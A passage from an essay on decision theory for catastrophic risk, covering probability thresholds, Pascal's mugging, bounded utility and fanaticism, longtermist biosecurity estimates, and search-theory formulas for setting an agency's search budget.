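Under this version, the ministry has much less excuse to ignore the pathogen. The superforecasters' median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, tail discounting ignores only a hundredth of that probability. If the ministry treats every way of going extinct as equally bad, a one-in-a-million reduction in the total risk still counts in full.

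In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith proposes that agents may ignore possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. A possibility is abnormal if it would need a special explanation if it happened. No particular order of the cards would need one, so his rule does not dismiss every order. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) give three arguments against the proposal. Smith has since replied and suggested ways to develop it. A rule based on abnormality seems poorly suited to deciding what to search for. An unprecedented catastrophe would need a lot of explanation, so following the rule might lead the ministry to ignore it even if it were fairly probable.

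### Choosing an option that is never better

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that a threshold can lead us to treat two options as equally good when one is clearly better. They imagine a committee choosing paint for a playground. The paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit is below the threshold, the rule treats the paints as equally good. But the safer paint is better if such a child visits and no worse otherwise, so the committee has good reason to choose it.

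Defenders can use the ignored outcomes to break ties. The committee first compares the paints without the cancer risk, finds them equal and then picks the safer one. Kosonen points out that the repaired rule still fails in more complicated cases. Suppose two strains of a virus each have a 6 in 100,000 chance of appearing, and they cannot both appear. One vaccine would save 100 people from either strain. The other would save 101 people from one strain and 102 from the other, so it is better whichever strain appears.

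With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, however, the rule favours the worse vaccine. That vaccine has a 12 in 100,000 chance of saving exactly 100 people, which is above the threshold. The better vaccine has a 6 in 100,000 chance of saving 101 people and an equal chance of saving 102. Both chances are below the threshold, so the rule treats the better vaccine as useless. The tie-breaker doesn't apply because the two vaccines aren't tied under the rule. Tail discounting avoids this mistake too, and Kosonen's main objection to it concerns agents who make several choices in a row.

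### Paying to avoid information

An agent that ignores a probability may have to take it seriously after learning something new. Kosonen illustrates this problem with two lottery tickets. One wins a fortune if all seven of the holder's numbers come up, and the other wins a modest prize if at least five do. Suppose the chances are 1 in a million for the fortune and 1 in 1,000 for the modest prize, and the holder ignores any probability below 1 in 10,000. She owns the ticket for the modest prize and regards the other as worthless.

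If she learns that at least five of her numbers have come up, her chance of having all seven rises to 1 in 1,000. She would then swap her ticket for the one that might win a fortune. Before the draw, she can foresee this swap, and she thinks it would leave her with a worthless ticket. She will therefore pay a fee to prevent anyone from offering her the swap, even though she could keep her original ticket for free by refusing.

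The same thing can happen with a search. In the earlier example, a government faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion, and a remedy cost $2 billion. Suppose the government ignores anything less likely than 1 in 1,000 and is offered a free search that would detect a real threat 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when there is none. An alarm would raise the probability of the threat to 1 in 126, which is above the threshold, so the government would buy the remedy. But before the search, it ignores the threat and so expects any alarm to be false. It therefore expects the search to waste an average of $20 million, which is 1 per cent of $2 billion.

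The government would pay up to $20 million to prevent a free search that is worth about $780 million to a utility-maximiser. Under tail discounting it would still pay about $18 million. Good's theorem about free observations does not hold for an agent that ignores small probabilities. This objection is particularly damaging here because the purpose of a search is to find evidence that could raise a very small probability.

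Kosonen examines one possible defence, in which the agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. The government could decide now to ignore any alarm, and it would then have no reason to pay to avoid the search. But if an alarm came, the government would have to do nothing about a 1 in 126 chance of losing $10 trillion.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which outcomes to ignore, including tail discounting, leads either to fanaticism (letting tiny chances of huge payoffs dictate choices) or to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't solve the problem. Critics of thresholds still have to explain what an agent should do about Pascal's mugging, and Kosonen concludes that every approach to such cases has implausible consequences. But the objections to thresholds are strong enough that a low probability alone is a poor reason to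 reject a search.

### Zero probability and zero attention

Thresholds are appealing in large part because nobody can investigate everything. Adler thinks fully rational policymakers would not need thresholds, so any justification for them must be that real policymakers have limited time and ability. But an agent can decline to investigate a threat without assigning it zero probability or leaving it out of its calculations.

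Consider how the value of a search falls with the probability of the threat. With the same $10 trillion loss and $2 billion remedy, a perfect search is worth:

| Probability of the threat | Value of a perfect search |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | About $1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About $10,000 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | About $10 |

A government should not pay for a $50,000 study of a threat with a probability of one in a billion. Even a memo about the threat may not be worth an official's time. The government can reach this conclusion by ordinary expected utility, without a probability threshold, and can change its mind if a study becomes cheaper or the possible loss turns out to be larger.

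A government that keeps the one-in-a-billion estimate can also respond to evidence. Suppose a reliable laboratory reports a result that is 100,000 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not. The probability rises to about 1 in 10,000, and a perfect search is now worth about $1 billion. A government that had given the threat zero probability would still not search, because updating on evidence leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

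An agent can reason this way without assigning a probability to every threat. It can put everything it hasn't examined into one category, such as "some other cause", and give that category a small positive probability. When evidence points to a particular threat, the agent can take that threat out of the category and estimate its probability separately.

Some small probabilities are also much better founded than others. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low probabilities that come from a known process, such as a series of coin flips, from those that reflect the agent's own uncertainty. The chance of 50 heads in a row is about one in a quadrillion, and anyone can check the calculation. If someone gives the same figure for an unfamiliar catastrophe, it is probably a guess. That may justify ignoring the figure, but it doesn't justify replacing it with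 zero, since doubt about a very low estimate should usually raise the estimate.

An agent who considers each threat alone when deciding what deserves attention can still make the same mistake as one who uses a threshold. Suppose there are 10,000 unrelated threats like the one in the table, each with a probability of one in a billion. A separate search for each would be worth only about $10,000, so the government might reasonably investigate none of them. But a single search that could detect any of them would be worth about $100 million. Similarly, some hospitals test patients with unexplained illnesses for a wide range of infections, so they don't have to decide in advance which unlikely pathogen to look for.

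## How far the size of a loss can outweigh its improbability

If no probability is too small to count, the size of the possible losses can determine a decision almost entirely. This goes badly wrong in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger threatens mass murder by magic and a utility-maximiser seems obliged to pay him five dollars. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the case in a 2007 LessWrong post and traced the problem to the fact that a very short description can specify a very large number.

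### Why the stakes can outgrow the improbability

A common way to assign probabilities to untested hypotheses is to favour simple ones. Solomonoff induction formalises this by halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit (a 0 or a 1) in the shortest computer program that describes it. A hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than another therefore starts out about a million times less probable.

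This penalty sounds severe, but the number of lives in a hypothesis can grow much faster than its description. Yudkowsky uses a notation in which one arrow stands for ordinary powers, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows stand for repeated powers:

3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a power tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high. The mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The extra arrow makes the threat only slightly longer to describe, so it lowers the threat's probability very little.

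As a toy example of how this affects expected utility, suppose a hypothesis that takes k bits to describe has a probability of 1/2^k and puts 2^(2^k) lives at stake.

| Bits | Probability | Lives at stake | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 256 | 32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 1/32 | About 4.3 billion | About 134 million |

Each row adds more expected deaths than all the rows above it combined, so the total grows without limit, and the least probable hypotheses contribute the most to it.

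In 2007, Peter de Blanc proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent whose utility function is computable and unbounded has no defined expected utility for any act. He assumed that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and that each probability is at least as large as a positive bound a computer could calculate for that hypothesis. Infinitely many hypotheses then each change the expected-utility sum by a substantial amount, so the sum never converges.

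### Muggings without a mugger

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where he regretted having made it look like a problem about muggers. An agent that considers every hypothesis would consider the mugger's story even if nobody told it. Improbable scenarios in which its slightest action affects vast numbers of people would dominate its decisions, and even less probable scenarios would outweigh those.

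This is a serious difficulty for an agent that searches for unknown catastrophes, because searching involves thinking up hypotheses. Suppose the ministry asks its scientists to list every threat they can imagine, and one suggests that the world is a simulation whose owner will kill 10^(10^100) people if the ministry opens its clinics. The expected loss from this threat outweighs that from every pathogen on the list, and a colleague could produce a still greater one by suggesting a larger number. The ministry could never finish the list, since the next entry might outweigh all the others. It also couldn't calculate the value of a search, which is the difference between two expected utilities, because both would be undefined.

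Ordinary catastrophes do not cause this problem. In Bostrom's version of the mugging, the stranger offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness, and Yudkowsky would give the offer a probability below 1 in 10^18. He thinks the same answer might work for 10^100 lives, because a full description of the mugger's powers, motives and home universe would probably take more than 332 bits, which puts the probability below 1 in 10^100. It fails for 10^(10^100) lives, because nobody can plausibly claim that the story takes 10^100 bits to write down.

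Yudkowsky also complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal that mentions high stakes, even when the probability is not especially low. A 1 in 5,000 chance of a large asteroid impact in a century is far higher than the chance that the mugger's threat is real.

### Whether opposite threats cancel

Some of the first commenters on the LessWrong post replied that every threat has an opposite. The stranger might kill the people only if he gets the money. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out and the agent can keep its five dollars.

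Yudkowsky answers that the two probabilities would have to be almost exactly equal to cancel out. If 10^100 lives depend on the choice and the probabilities differ by only 1 in 10^50, the expected difference is still 10^50 lives. The stranger's words are also evidence for one side or the other. One commenter argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and another that a stranger with such an obvious motive to lie deserves no trust. Either could be right, but the two considerations are very unlikely to balance to 50 decimal places.

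Perfect balance would not help an agent that can search, either. Suppose there is a 1 in 10^20 chance that paying will save 10^100 people and an equal chance that it will kill them. Apart from the five dollars, paying has an expected value of zero. But a perfect test would let the agent pay only if paying saves people, so the test would save an expected 10^80 lives. A utility-maximiser would therefore refuse to pay the mugger but spend everything it had on investigating him.

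### A penalty on influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different reply, which lowers the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people it would let one agent affect. If a single decision settles the fate of N people, very few of those people can be the one who makes it. Someone picked at random therefore has only about a 1/N chance of having that much influence. Before the agent sees any evidence, the expected number of lives at stake is about

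N × 1/N = 1.

The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Investigating his claim would be worth about one life at most, because information about a threat cannot be worth more than the expected loss from it. Infinitely many hypotheses that each add an expected loss of one life would still make the total infinite, so Yudkowsky combines Hanson's penalty with the usual penalty for hypotheses with long descriptions.

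The main objection is that the penalty seems to make strong evidence useless. Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger claims power over 10^(10^100) lives and tears open the sky in blue fire to prove it. To make the claim believable, this evidence would have to be about 10^(10^100) times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. No human experience can be that strong, because the chance that a malfunctioning brain produced it is always greater than one in 10^(10^100). So the victim, whom Yudkowsky calls Pascal's muggle, still doesn't believe the mugger after seeing the sky torn open.

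The muggle would also have to reject good science. Suppose a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy and imply that humanity could one day have 10^(10^100) descendants. People alive today could prevent those descendants from ever existing. Under the penalty, influence on that scale is almost impossible, so the muggle would conclude that the equations were wrong.

The objection is weaker when applied to her actions. If the fire in the sky is a billion times as likely when the mugger is honest as when he is lying, seeing it raises the probability that he is honest from 1/N to a billion/N. The expected number of lives saved by paying him rises from one to a billion, so she pays. Her choice depends on the strength of the evidence and hardly at all on the number the mugger names, which is how a ministry ought to respond to alarms. It is still odd for her to pay a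 man she is practically certain is lying. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this, and thought that someone who saw the sky open should conclude that her original probabilities were wrong. He called the combined penalty his best current idea and expected others to find flaws in it.

The penalty does not make more familiar risks negligible. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that their future depends on the hundred billion or so humans who live early in history. The prior probability of being one of those humans is around 1 in 10^68. Overcoming those odds takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he argues that looking around an ordinary room on Earth supplies enough, as long as few beings elsewhere have the same experience.

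### A limit on utility

Bounded utility deals with the mugger directly by limiting how much any loss can count. For example, an agent might score the loss of n lives as

n / (n + 10 billion).

The loss of 8 billion lives scores 0.44, and no loss scores as high as 1. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the expected score cannot exceed 1, so the sums converge. If the mugger's threat has a probability of 1 in 10^20, its expected score is at most 10^-20, far less than the score for one certain death.

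The ministry's decision stays the same on this scale. A one in a million chance of losing 8 billion lives scores about 44 in 100 million, and the 500 lives that the clinics save score 5 in 100 million. The pathogen counts for about nine times as much as the clinics, compared with 16 times if every death counts equally. But the result depends on the 10 billion in the formula, and nobody knows how to choose that number. If it were 10 million, the clinics would count for 50 times as much as the pathogen.

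Defenders of bounded utility can accept that later deaths are as tragic as earlier ones. They can say that the badness of a loss grows without limit, but the weight it should get in a risky decision does not. Even so, an agent using this scale will make some strange choices. Suppose it must choose between the certain loss of 100 billion lives and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of losing a trillion lives and a 10 per cent chance of losing none. The certain loss scores 0.909 and the gamble 0.891, so the agent gambles, although the gamble's expected number of deaths is nine times as high.

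The agent's concern for living people can also depend on unrelated events. If it learned that a forgotten disaster had killed 100 billion people in another galaxy, the loss of the Earth's present population of 8 billion would add only 0.006 to its score, about a seventieth of what it would have added before.

### Trading probability for value in small steps

The mugging is an extreme case of fanaticism, the thesis that a chance of a good or harm, however small, can outweigh a certain one if the stakes are large enough. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) illustrates it with a choice between saving one life for certain and funding speculative research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Many people would save the life, but even when the stakes are finite, fanaticism is hard to reject without giving up something else that seems obvious.

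An online *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper illustrates the argument with numbers. The first option is certain to save some number of people, and the second has a 0.999999 chance of saving vastly more. Nearly everyone would exchange the first for the second, since the extra risk is one in a million. Another similar exchange lowers the chance of success to 0.999999², and further exchanges keep lowering it. After about 14 million exchanges, it is below one in a million, and after about 230 million it is below 1 in 10^100. If each option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

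The argument relies on two principles. One is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a very slight reduction in the chance of winning it. The other is transitivity, which means that when A is better than B, and B is better than C, A must also be better than C.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) proves that every theory of how to value uncertain options must accept at least one of three unwelcome results. The theory may be reckless, recommending that people risk any gain, however great, for a tiny chance of an even greater one. It may be timid, allowing people to pass up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny transitivity. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two. It is reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate winning tomorrow's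 lottery, and it is timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop.

Bounded utility is a timid theory. Suppose an agent uses the scale above for lives saved and is sure of saving a trillion people, which scores 0.9901. A 99 per cent chance of saving any larger number has an expected score below 0.99. The agent will therefore refuse to accept a 1 per cent chance of failure, even to save a trillion trillion people.

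### Equal chances for every person

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) thinks the best argument for fanaticism starts from the interests of individuals. It relies on the premise that if two options give every person exactly the same chances, neither option is better.

Suppose the ministry could either save 8,000 people for certain, chosen at random from the world's 8 billion, or take a one in a million chance of saving everybody. Each person has a one in a million chance of being saved under either option, so nobody has a reason of their own to prefer one to the other. If the options are therefore equally good, the one in a million chance of saving everybody must be better than saving 500 people for certain. The same reasoning leads to fanaticism when it is applied to smaller chances and larger populations.

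Tarsney rejects the assumption about equal chances. He imagines that a black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years and that humanity can build only one of two designs of escape ship. Each design depends on a different theory of physics being true, and scientists consider the two theories equally likely. The universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations if the first theory is true, but humans are probably alone if the second is. The choice makes no difference to any individual's chances, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to build the ship that works if humans are alone, because the other choice risks leaving the universe without intelligent life.

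Tarsney's example is persuasive, but it doesn't support opening the clinics. In the ministry's case, the same concern is a reason to take the chance of saving everybody, because the death of all 8 billion people would also end humanity. His objection removes one argument for treating the two options as equally good, but it doesn't show that the search is a mistake.

### Three lottery tickets

An agent that accepts fanaticism can also end up choosing something that is certain to turn out worse. Tarsney's argument for this uses gambles with doubling prizes, like the St. Petersburg game. Measure the prizes in units of utility, and suppose there are three tickets:

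- A gold ticket pays 8, 16, 32 and so on, depending on a blue coin.
- A silver ticket depends on the same coin and always pays half as much as the gold one.
- A green ticket pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, depending on a separate green coin.

An agent with unbounded utility chooses between a gold ticket and a silver one. If she chooses gold, she will see her prize and can then swap it for a green ticket. Every possible prize is finite and the green ticket has infinite expected utility, so she knows that she will swap whatever she wins, and choosing gold amounts to choosing green. She takes silver because it offers twice as much as green at the same odds. Had she chosen gold and kept her prize, she would have received twice as much as she did with silver, however the coin landed.

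A fanatic could answer that nobody will ever sell such tickets, but the agent in de Blanc's proof could not, because it faces infinitely many possible outcomes in every decision. Tarsney thinks a fanatic's best reply is to accept that rational agents sometimes do badly when infinities are involved, though he still counts this as a considerable drawback.

*In Defence of Moderation*, by the philosopher Jacob Barrett, opposes Wilkinson and defends the ordinary view that tiny probabilities of enormous value deserve only limited weight. (A different Barrett made the model comparing asteroid deflection with food stockpiles.) He argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism damage only the less plausible versions of this view, and that others also create difficulties for fanatics. He compares expected value to classical mechanics, which works for objects of ordinary size and speed but fails at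 the extremes. The comparison is limited because physicists have a better theory for the extremes, while decision theorists do not agree on one.

### A circle of preferences

Tarsney argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to tiny probabilities. An agent may value outcomes on any bounded scale that ranks better outcomes higher, however high the bound, or may have no settled preference in extreme cases. She can rank any finite set of options by expected value, but she cannot rationally plan to follow it without limit, because of gambles like the three tickets.

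He also rules out the opposite extreme. Real decisions seldom offer a choice between a certain good and a tiny chance of a greater one, though most discussions of fanaticism compare the two. Humanity might survive or die out whatever the ministry does, and its spending changes the probability only slightly. People who object to chasing tiny probabilities usually object to chasing small changes in probability too. They would want a rule that a large enough benefit, received whatever happens, is always better than a small enough shift in probability between two outcomes, however much better one outcome is than the other.

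Tarsney showed in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that this rule leads to circular preferences. The table uses an unrealistically large threshold to keep the example short. It has four equally likely states of the world, and the numbers are units of some benefit. Under the rule, a certain gain of one unit always beats a one-in-four shift in probability.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
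|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down the table adds one unit in every state and removes five from a single state. An agent who follows the rule accepts every step, because she prefers a certain gain of one unit to avoiding a one in four chance of losing five. So she prefers B to A, C to B, D to C and E to D. But A gives her five units for certain and E only four, so she must also prefer A to E.

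A smaller threshold makes the circle of preferences longer but does not remove it. An agent that disregards shifts of less than 1 in 10^15 would need about 10^15 steps to complete the circle, and no swindler could lead her through that many trades. Tarsney accepts that this weakens the objection but still thinks circular preferences are too serious a flaw to accept.

If he is right, any acceptable theory must sometimes let a tiny shift in probability outweigh a substantial certain benefit. Theories with bounded utility do this too. Suppose an agent with a bounded utility scale expects humanity to have a long and happy future, close to the top of the scale. Saving one more life would add almost no utility, while extinction would lower utility by a large part of the scale. The agent may then prefer a minute reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life.

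### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Tarsney also argues for following expected value in many cases without assuming that the agent is a utility-maximiser. This argument, which he first made in *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), requires only that an agent choose an option that stochastically dominates the alternatives. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value and more likely to reach some level.

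A long shot considered on its own never dominates a sure thing, because it is less likely to achieve a modest success. But if an agent cares about the total value in the universe, it must also consider everything its choice does not affect, such as past lives and distant civilisations. It has very little idea how much value all of this contains.

Suppose a sure option adds s lives' worth of value and a long shot has a probability p of adding a larger amount, G. Pick any target for the total value of the universe. The sure option makes the difference only if everything else falls short of the target by less than s. The long shot makes the difference only if it succeeds and everything else falls short by less than G. If the value of everything else could lie almost anywhere in a range much wider than G, a shortfall of less than G is about G/s times as likely as a shortfall of less than s. The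 long shot is therefore more likely to reach every target if

p × G > s,

which is the same as having the higher expected value.

The result changes when G is much larger than the range, W. The long shot can raise the chance of reaching any target by at most p, while the sure option raises it by roughly s/W for targets in the middle of the range. The long shot then dominates only if p is greater than about s/W, however large G is. Tarsney's proofs also require extreme values of the background total to be reasonably likely, so that the long shot is at least as likely as the sure option to reach very high or very low targets.

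He thinks W must be very large. Historians' estimates of how many people have ever lived are uncertain by billions. Many more animals have lived, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on the whole. He assumes an average vertebrate counts for at least one ten-thousandth as much as a human.

Suppose W is 10^14 human lives. The 8 billion lives in the ministry's case are few by comparison, so the options can be compared by expected lives saved. If the search and the remedy both work, the search saves 8,000 lives in expectation and the alternative saves 500. The mugger's case is much weaker. If five dollars could otherwise save about one seven-hundredth of a life, paying him is worthwhile only if the probability that his story is true is above roughly 1 in 10^17, however many people he threatens.

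This strong result follows from a modest principle, but it applies only to an agent that adds up value impartially across all beings and all of history. A ministry that cares only about its own citizens has no reason to consider the welfare of prehistoric animals when it sets its budget, so it has far less background uncertainty.

### How many future lives are at stake

The stakes rise far above 8 billion lives if future people count. Tarsney estimates how much good a dollar could do by reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology:

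1. The superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent. Tarsney assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of this, or 1 in 1,000.
2. He takes an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that $250 billion of spending on biosecurity would reduce such a risk by at least 1 per cent of its size. The absolute reduction is 1 in 100,000.
3. If every dollar does equally well, each one reduces the chance of extinction by 1/100,000 ÷ 250 billion = 4 × 10^-17.
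4. If 10 billion people live in each century for the next billion years, survival is worth 10^17 lives, and each dollar saves 4 × 10^-17 × 10^17 = 4 lives in expectation.

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that giving vitamin A to children saves a life for about every $3,500 spent. Biosecurity would be 14,000 times as cost-effective.

1 in 1,000 is probably higher than the superforecasters' estimate, since their separate medians for engineered and natural pathogens add up to about 1 in 8,500. Even at 1 in 8,500, biosecurity would still be more than 1,600 times as cost-effective as vitamin A. Nearly all of that advantage comes from counting the 10^17 future lives.

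The philosopher David Thorstad thinks estimates of this kind are far too high. If humanity survives this century, it could still die out in the next one or the one after that. In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. Surviving the present century is then worth

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth

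f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on the size of the risk, r. When r is higher, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can expect a proportionately shorter future. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only as much as one century of human life.

In Tarsney's example, spending $250 billion on biosecurity removes a thousandth of this century's extinction risk. On Thorstad's model, with 10 billion lives in a century, that reduction is worth 10 million lives, or $25,000 per life. This would still do a great deal of good, but vitamin A supplements would save about seven times as many lives per dollar. Other critics add that the future population might stay well below what the Earth can support, which would reduce the benefit further.

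The usual reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Some people think we are in a "time of perils" and that the danger will fall once humanity has wiser institutions and settlements on other planets. But for humanity to have a good chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction per century would have to fall from about 1 per cent to around 1 in 10 million.

Tarsney thinks it would still be overconfident to give this hypothesis a probability below 1 in 1,000. At that probability, survival is worth at least 10^14 lives, and biosecurity saves a life for about $250. Biosecurity saves more lives per dollar than vitamin A as long as the chance of the billion-year future is above about 1 in 16,000. Uncertainty can also raise an estimate. If the number of future lives is equally likely to be 10^16 or 10^18, the average is about five times the middle figure of 10^17.

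An even smaller probability can matter if the possible future is larger. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation spread across the galaxies could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives in digital form. If there is only a one in a billion billion chance of this, the expected number of lives is still 10^34.

Thorstad's model makes a strong case against simply multiplying a reduction in risk by 10^17, but it does not show that the time of perils has a probability below 1 in 16,000. The reply's own weakness is that it assigns a probability to a very large future without much evidence for that probability. Anyone could defend a threatened estimate the same way, by imagining a future a trillion times larger and giving it a one in a billion chance. A utility-maximiser with unbounded utility has to take each of these suggestions seriously, along with equally large futures full of suffering, which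 could reduce the value of survival or make it negative.

Someone who is not a utility-maximiser can instead ask whether biosecurity passes Tarsney's test of dominance. On his cautious figures, spending $3,500 on biosecurity reduces the risk of extinction by 1.4 × 10^-13, and humanity, if it survives, has a 1 in 100 chance of realising most of its potential. The probability that the money secures that future is therefore 1.4 × 10^-15. The same amount spent on vitamin A saves one life, so if W is 10^14 lives, biosecurity needs a probability of about 10^-14 to pass, which is about seven times the probability it has.

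Benjamin Todd's more optimistic estimate, that $100 billion could reduce the total risk by one percentage point, gives 3.5 × 10^-12, which passes easily. Tarsney expects a careful analysis to favour biosecurity. But if the agent ignored animals and W were only a few billion lives, neither estimate would come close to passing.

The test is less strict about remote dangers in daily life. A healthy person might be carrying an unknown pathogen that could kill everyone. With 10^52 lives at stake, maximizing expected value could require her to give up restaurants and concerts and wear full protective equipment to work. But the chance that these precautions would save humanity is almost certainly too small, relative to the burden on her, to determine what she should do, so under the test she need not take them.

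## Setting a budget and knowing when to stop

Once an agency has decided how much an enormous loss should count, it should keep searching for the cause until the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar spent elsewhere. An agency can overspend even on a search that has been a good investment overall, because the last dollars may achieve less than they would elsewhere. To apply this rule, the agency needs to know how quickly extra spending improves its chance of finding the threat.

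### How detection improves with effort

During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed a theory of search for the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group to help the Navy find enemy submarines efficiently. Hong (2026) recounts in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* that Lawrence Stone and others later extended the theory, and that the US Coast Guard's rescue-planning software is based on it.

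The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the basic formula from a simple case. An aircraft flies over a patch of sea where a raft is equally likely to be anywhere, and the crew sees everything within a fixed distance of its path. The coverage, C, is the area the crew sweeps divided by the area of the patch, counting any spot twice if they sweep it twice. Now cut the path into n short pieces placed at random. Each piece sweeps a share C/n of the patch, so all n pieces miss the raft with probability

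(1 − C/n)ⁿ.

As n grows, this approaches e^(−C), where e is about 2.718. The chance of finding the raft is therefore 1 − e^(−C).

A crew searching at random with a coverage of 1 finds the raft 63 per cent of the time, because it sweeps some spots repeatedly and others not at all. Doubling the coverage raises the figure to 86 per cent. An organised search should do better. At a coverage of 1, a perfect sensor flown in parallel strips would find every raft, and the standard model of human eyesight gives 79 per cent. But that model is too optimistic for small objects and poor conditions, and drifting rafts and navigation errors bring the results of real searches closer to those of a random one.

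If money buys coverage at a steady rate, the chance of finding a threat after spending x is

1 − e^(−x/s),

where s is the amount that would find about 63 per cent of such threats. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought this kind of formula fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks elsewhere. For an unprecedented catastrophe, s is a guess.

### The logarithmic budget

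Let p be the probability that the threat exists and L the loss that finding it would avert. After spending x, the expected loss that remains plus the money spent is

pL e^(−x/s) + x.

The next dollar reduces the expected loss by (pL/s) e^(−x/s). If a dollar elsewhere does a dollar's worth of good, the agency should stop when this falls to 1, which gives

x = s ln(pL/s).

In the earlier $10 trillion example, the expected loss was $1 billion. Suppose s is $100 million and the cost of the remedy is small enough to ignore. The first $100 million of searching averts $632 million of expected loss, the second $233 million and the third $86 million, which is less than the search costs. The agency should therefore stop partway through the third, at about $230 million. By then it has a 90 per cent chance of having found the threat, if the threat exists.

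If the expected loss were a thousand times larger, the budget would rise only fourfold, to about $921 million. At that level the search would find 99.99 per cent of real threats, so spending more would achieve almost nothing. Large stakes alone therefore do not necessarily justify spending all of an agency's resources. Under the same formula, the best budget can also be zero. If the same threat had a probability of one in a million, the expected loss would be $10 million, and even the first dollar of searching would avert only 10 cents of expected loss.

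The search budget should also be smaller if the money could do more good elsewhere. If a dollar spent on clinics did $5 worth of good, the agency should stop searching after spending about $69 million.

An agency can reach the same stopping point by updating its estimate of the threat's probability as it searches. Tatsuno and Kisi (1982), in *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, studied a searcher who is unsure whether the object exists. The searcher should stop once the value of the object, multiplied by the chance of finding it in the next moment, is no more than the cost of searching for that moment. In the example, if the agency spends $230 million and finds nothing, the probability of the threat falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000, and the next dollar of searching only breaks even.

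The decision to stop is different for a searcher who knows that the object exists. In *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process* (Iida, 1984), the target is certainly in one of several places, and the searcher should continue until she finds it if the reward is large enough. If she fails to find it, she learns only that it is harder to find or somewhere else. People looking for a catastrophe seldom know that there is one to find, and part of the danger may be where they cannot search. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* allows for a place that nobody can search and a penalty for giving up without finding the object. Long-period comets partly fit this case, since years of clear results from asteroid surveys are little evidence about them.

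### Where the small budget fails

The formula applies to one threat, so a thousand unrelated threats, each with an expected loss of $1 billion and its own search, would justify spending $230 billion. An agency that could not afford this would have to choose where to look first. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* gives a rule for finding a single object hidden in one of several boxes, with the same reward wherever it is. For each box, the searcher multiplies the probability that the object is there by the chance that a search would find it, divides by the cost of the search, and then either searches the box with the highest result or stops. For threats of different sizes, the natural extension is to multiply by the loss as well.

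A search plan can fail if the probabilities behind it are wrong. Hong analyses a search for an object that is in one of two equally searchable places. Suppose the searcher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is in the first. By her estimates, the best plan is to spend about 2.2 times s there, or $220 million in the example, and then divide further spending equally between the two places. Before the spending is divided, she believes she had an 80 per cent chance of finding the object, but her chance was zero if it is in the second place. Hong proves that the believed and true chances both approach certainty if the search goes on long enough, but a limited budget may run out first.

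Detection can also improve more slowly than the formula assumes. If the agency doesn't know s, a long search that finds nothing is evidence both that the search is weak and that there is no threat. Tatsuno and Kisi use a gamma distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a positive number, for the searcher's power of detection. With a typical gamma distribution, the chance of missing the threat is 1/(1 + x/2s)², and the best budget grows with the cube root of the expected loss. The table keeps s at $100 million, so the first dollar is as effective in the uncertain case as when s is known.

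| Expected loss | Budget if s is known | Budget if s is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $230 million | $231 million |
| $1 trillion | $921 million | $4.1 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | $1.6 billion | $43 billion |

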